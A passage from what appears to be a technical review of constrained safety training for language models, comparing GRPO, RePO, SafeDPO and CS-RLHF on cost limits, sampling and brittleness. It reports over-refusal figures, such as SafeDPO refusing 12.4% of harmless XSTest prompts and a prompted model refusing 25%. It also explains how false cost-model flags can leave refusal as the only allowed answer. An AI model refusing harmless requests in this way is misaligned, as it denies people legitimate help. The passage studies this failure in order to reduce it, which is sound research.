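Han found another way for a limit to fail in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular alternative to PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO standardises each response's score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the total score is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the harm probability and λ is the multiplier. The scores are 0.8 and 0.4 at λ = 0, and 0 and −2 at λ = 4. Both pairs become +1 and −1 when standardised, so the multiplier has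 no effect. Per-prompt multipliers would cancel in the same way, because GRPO standardises within each prompt. Girgis and colleagues analyse the more general case, in which raising one multiplier also changes the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints. They standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

A per-response constraint can make a model refuse harmless questions because of errors in the cost model. The CS-RLHF cost model wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe responses (4.7%). If the cost model flags every useful answer to a harmless question, the constraint allows only a refusal. Under an average limit, the same mistake adds a moderate penalty that a helpful answer can outweigh. For example, an answer with a reward of 4, a false cost of +1 and a multiplier of 0.5 still scores 3.5.

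SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. It uses no cost model, so something else must have caused these refusals. They probably come mainly from its training pairs, in which case they result from the data rather than the constraint.

RePO's evaluation used prompts chosen to test safety, so it provides little evidence about how the model handles ordinary questions. RePO's higher average reward is encouraging, but most of the prompts were harmful, so refusing a few harmless ones might barely change the average.

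Han's results show that safer behaviour doesn't have to come with many refusals. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harmful responses to 5.0%, about the same as training with corrected limits, but the instructed model refused 25% of the harmless test prompts, compared with 4% for the trained model. The training included a limit on refusals, and developers could add one to a per-prompt method too. They would have to apply it only to prompts known to be harmless, since a refusal is often the right answer to a harmful one.

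### Less pressure to be clearly safe, and more sampling

RePO trains on safe responses using only their reward, so nothing directly pushes a response from barely safe to clearly safe. A response with a cost of −0.1 meets the constraint, but annotators would call it unsafe about 47% of the time, compared with about 5% for a response with a cost of −3.

Peng and colleagues' models had average costs below −12, far from the border at zero. But a developer who wants a margin can't rely on this, and could instead penalise max(C + 3, 0), so that the penalty starts at −3 instead of zero. This would make the model safer on responses whose cost the cost model slightly underestimates, but it would also penalise some good answers.

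Per-prompt enforcement also requires more sampling, because limiting a prompt's mean cost or risk takes several responses to that prompt. GRPO already generates a group of responses for each prompt, which provides some of them. But if a prompt has a 1% risk of an unsafe response, only about 4% of groups of four, the size used in Han's experiments, will contain one.

The responses in a group can also all be harmful. Of 598 harmful prompts, Han kept the 130 on which the starting model gave both harmful and harmless responses in four attempts, because the others gave GRPO no difference in safety to learn from. The model presumably already responded safely to some of the discarded prompts, but a per-prompt limit matters most for any that always drew a harmful response. Training on those would need more samples or safe examples written by people.

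### Is a limit on every response too brittle?

RePO penalises individual responses, and its reported runs show no sign of a breakdown in safety or average reward, although Pandit and colleagues expected a limit on every response to be brittle.

However, RePO caps its penalty, which makes the penalty much milder than the constraint in the paper's theory. The results show that a capped penalty on each unsafe response can work, but not what would happen if a developer tried to eliminate the last violations with a cost model that is wrong on several percent of responses.

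Pandit and colleagues also rectify the cost of each response when choosing among several candidates. They prove that if at least one candidate meets the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most a small amount. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, as does their theorem about training. They tested the method on 80 prompts with ten candidates each. A human expert judged 76 of the responses chosen from the CS-RLHF model safe, and 73 both safe and helpful. The figures for the Safe RLHF model were 49 and 44. Because the models also differed, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, but penalizing each response didn't prevent helpful answers.

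Scoring errors also do less harm when a strict rule is used to choose among finished candidates than when it is used in training. A wrong score can lead to one bad choice, but it doesn't change the model or raise a multiplier that affects every other prompt.
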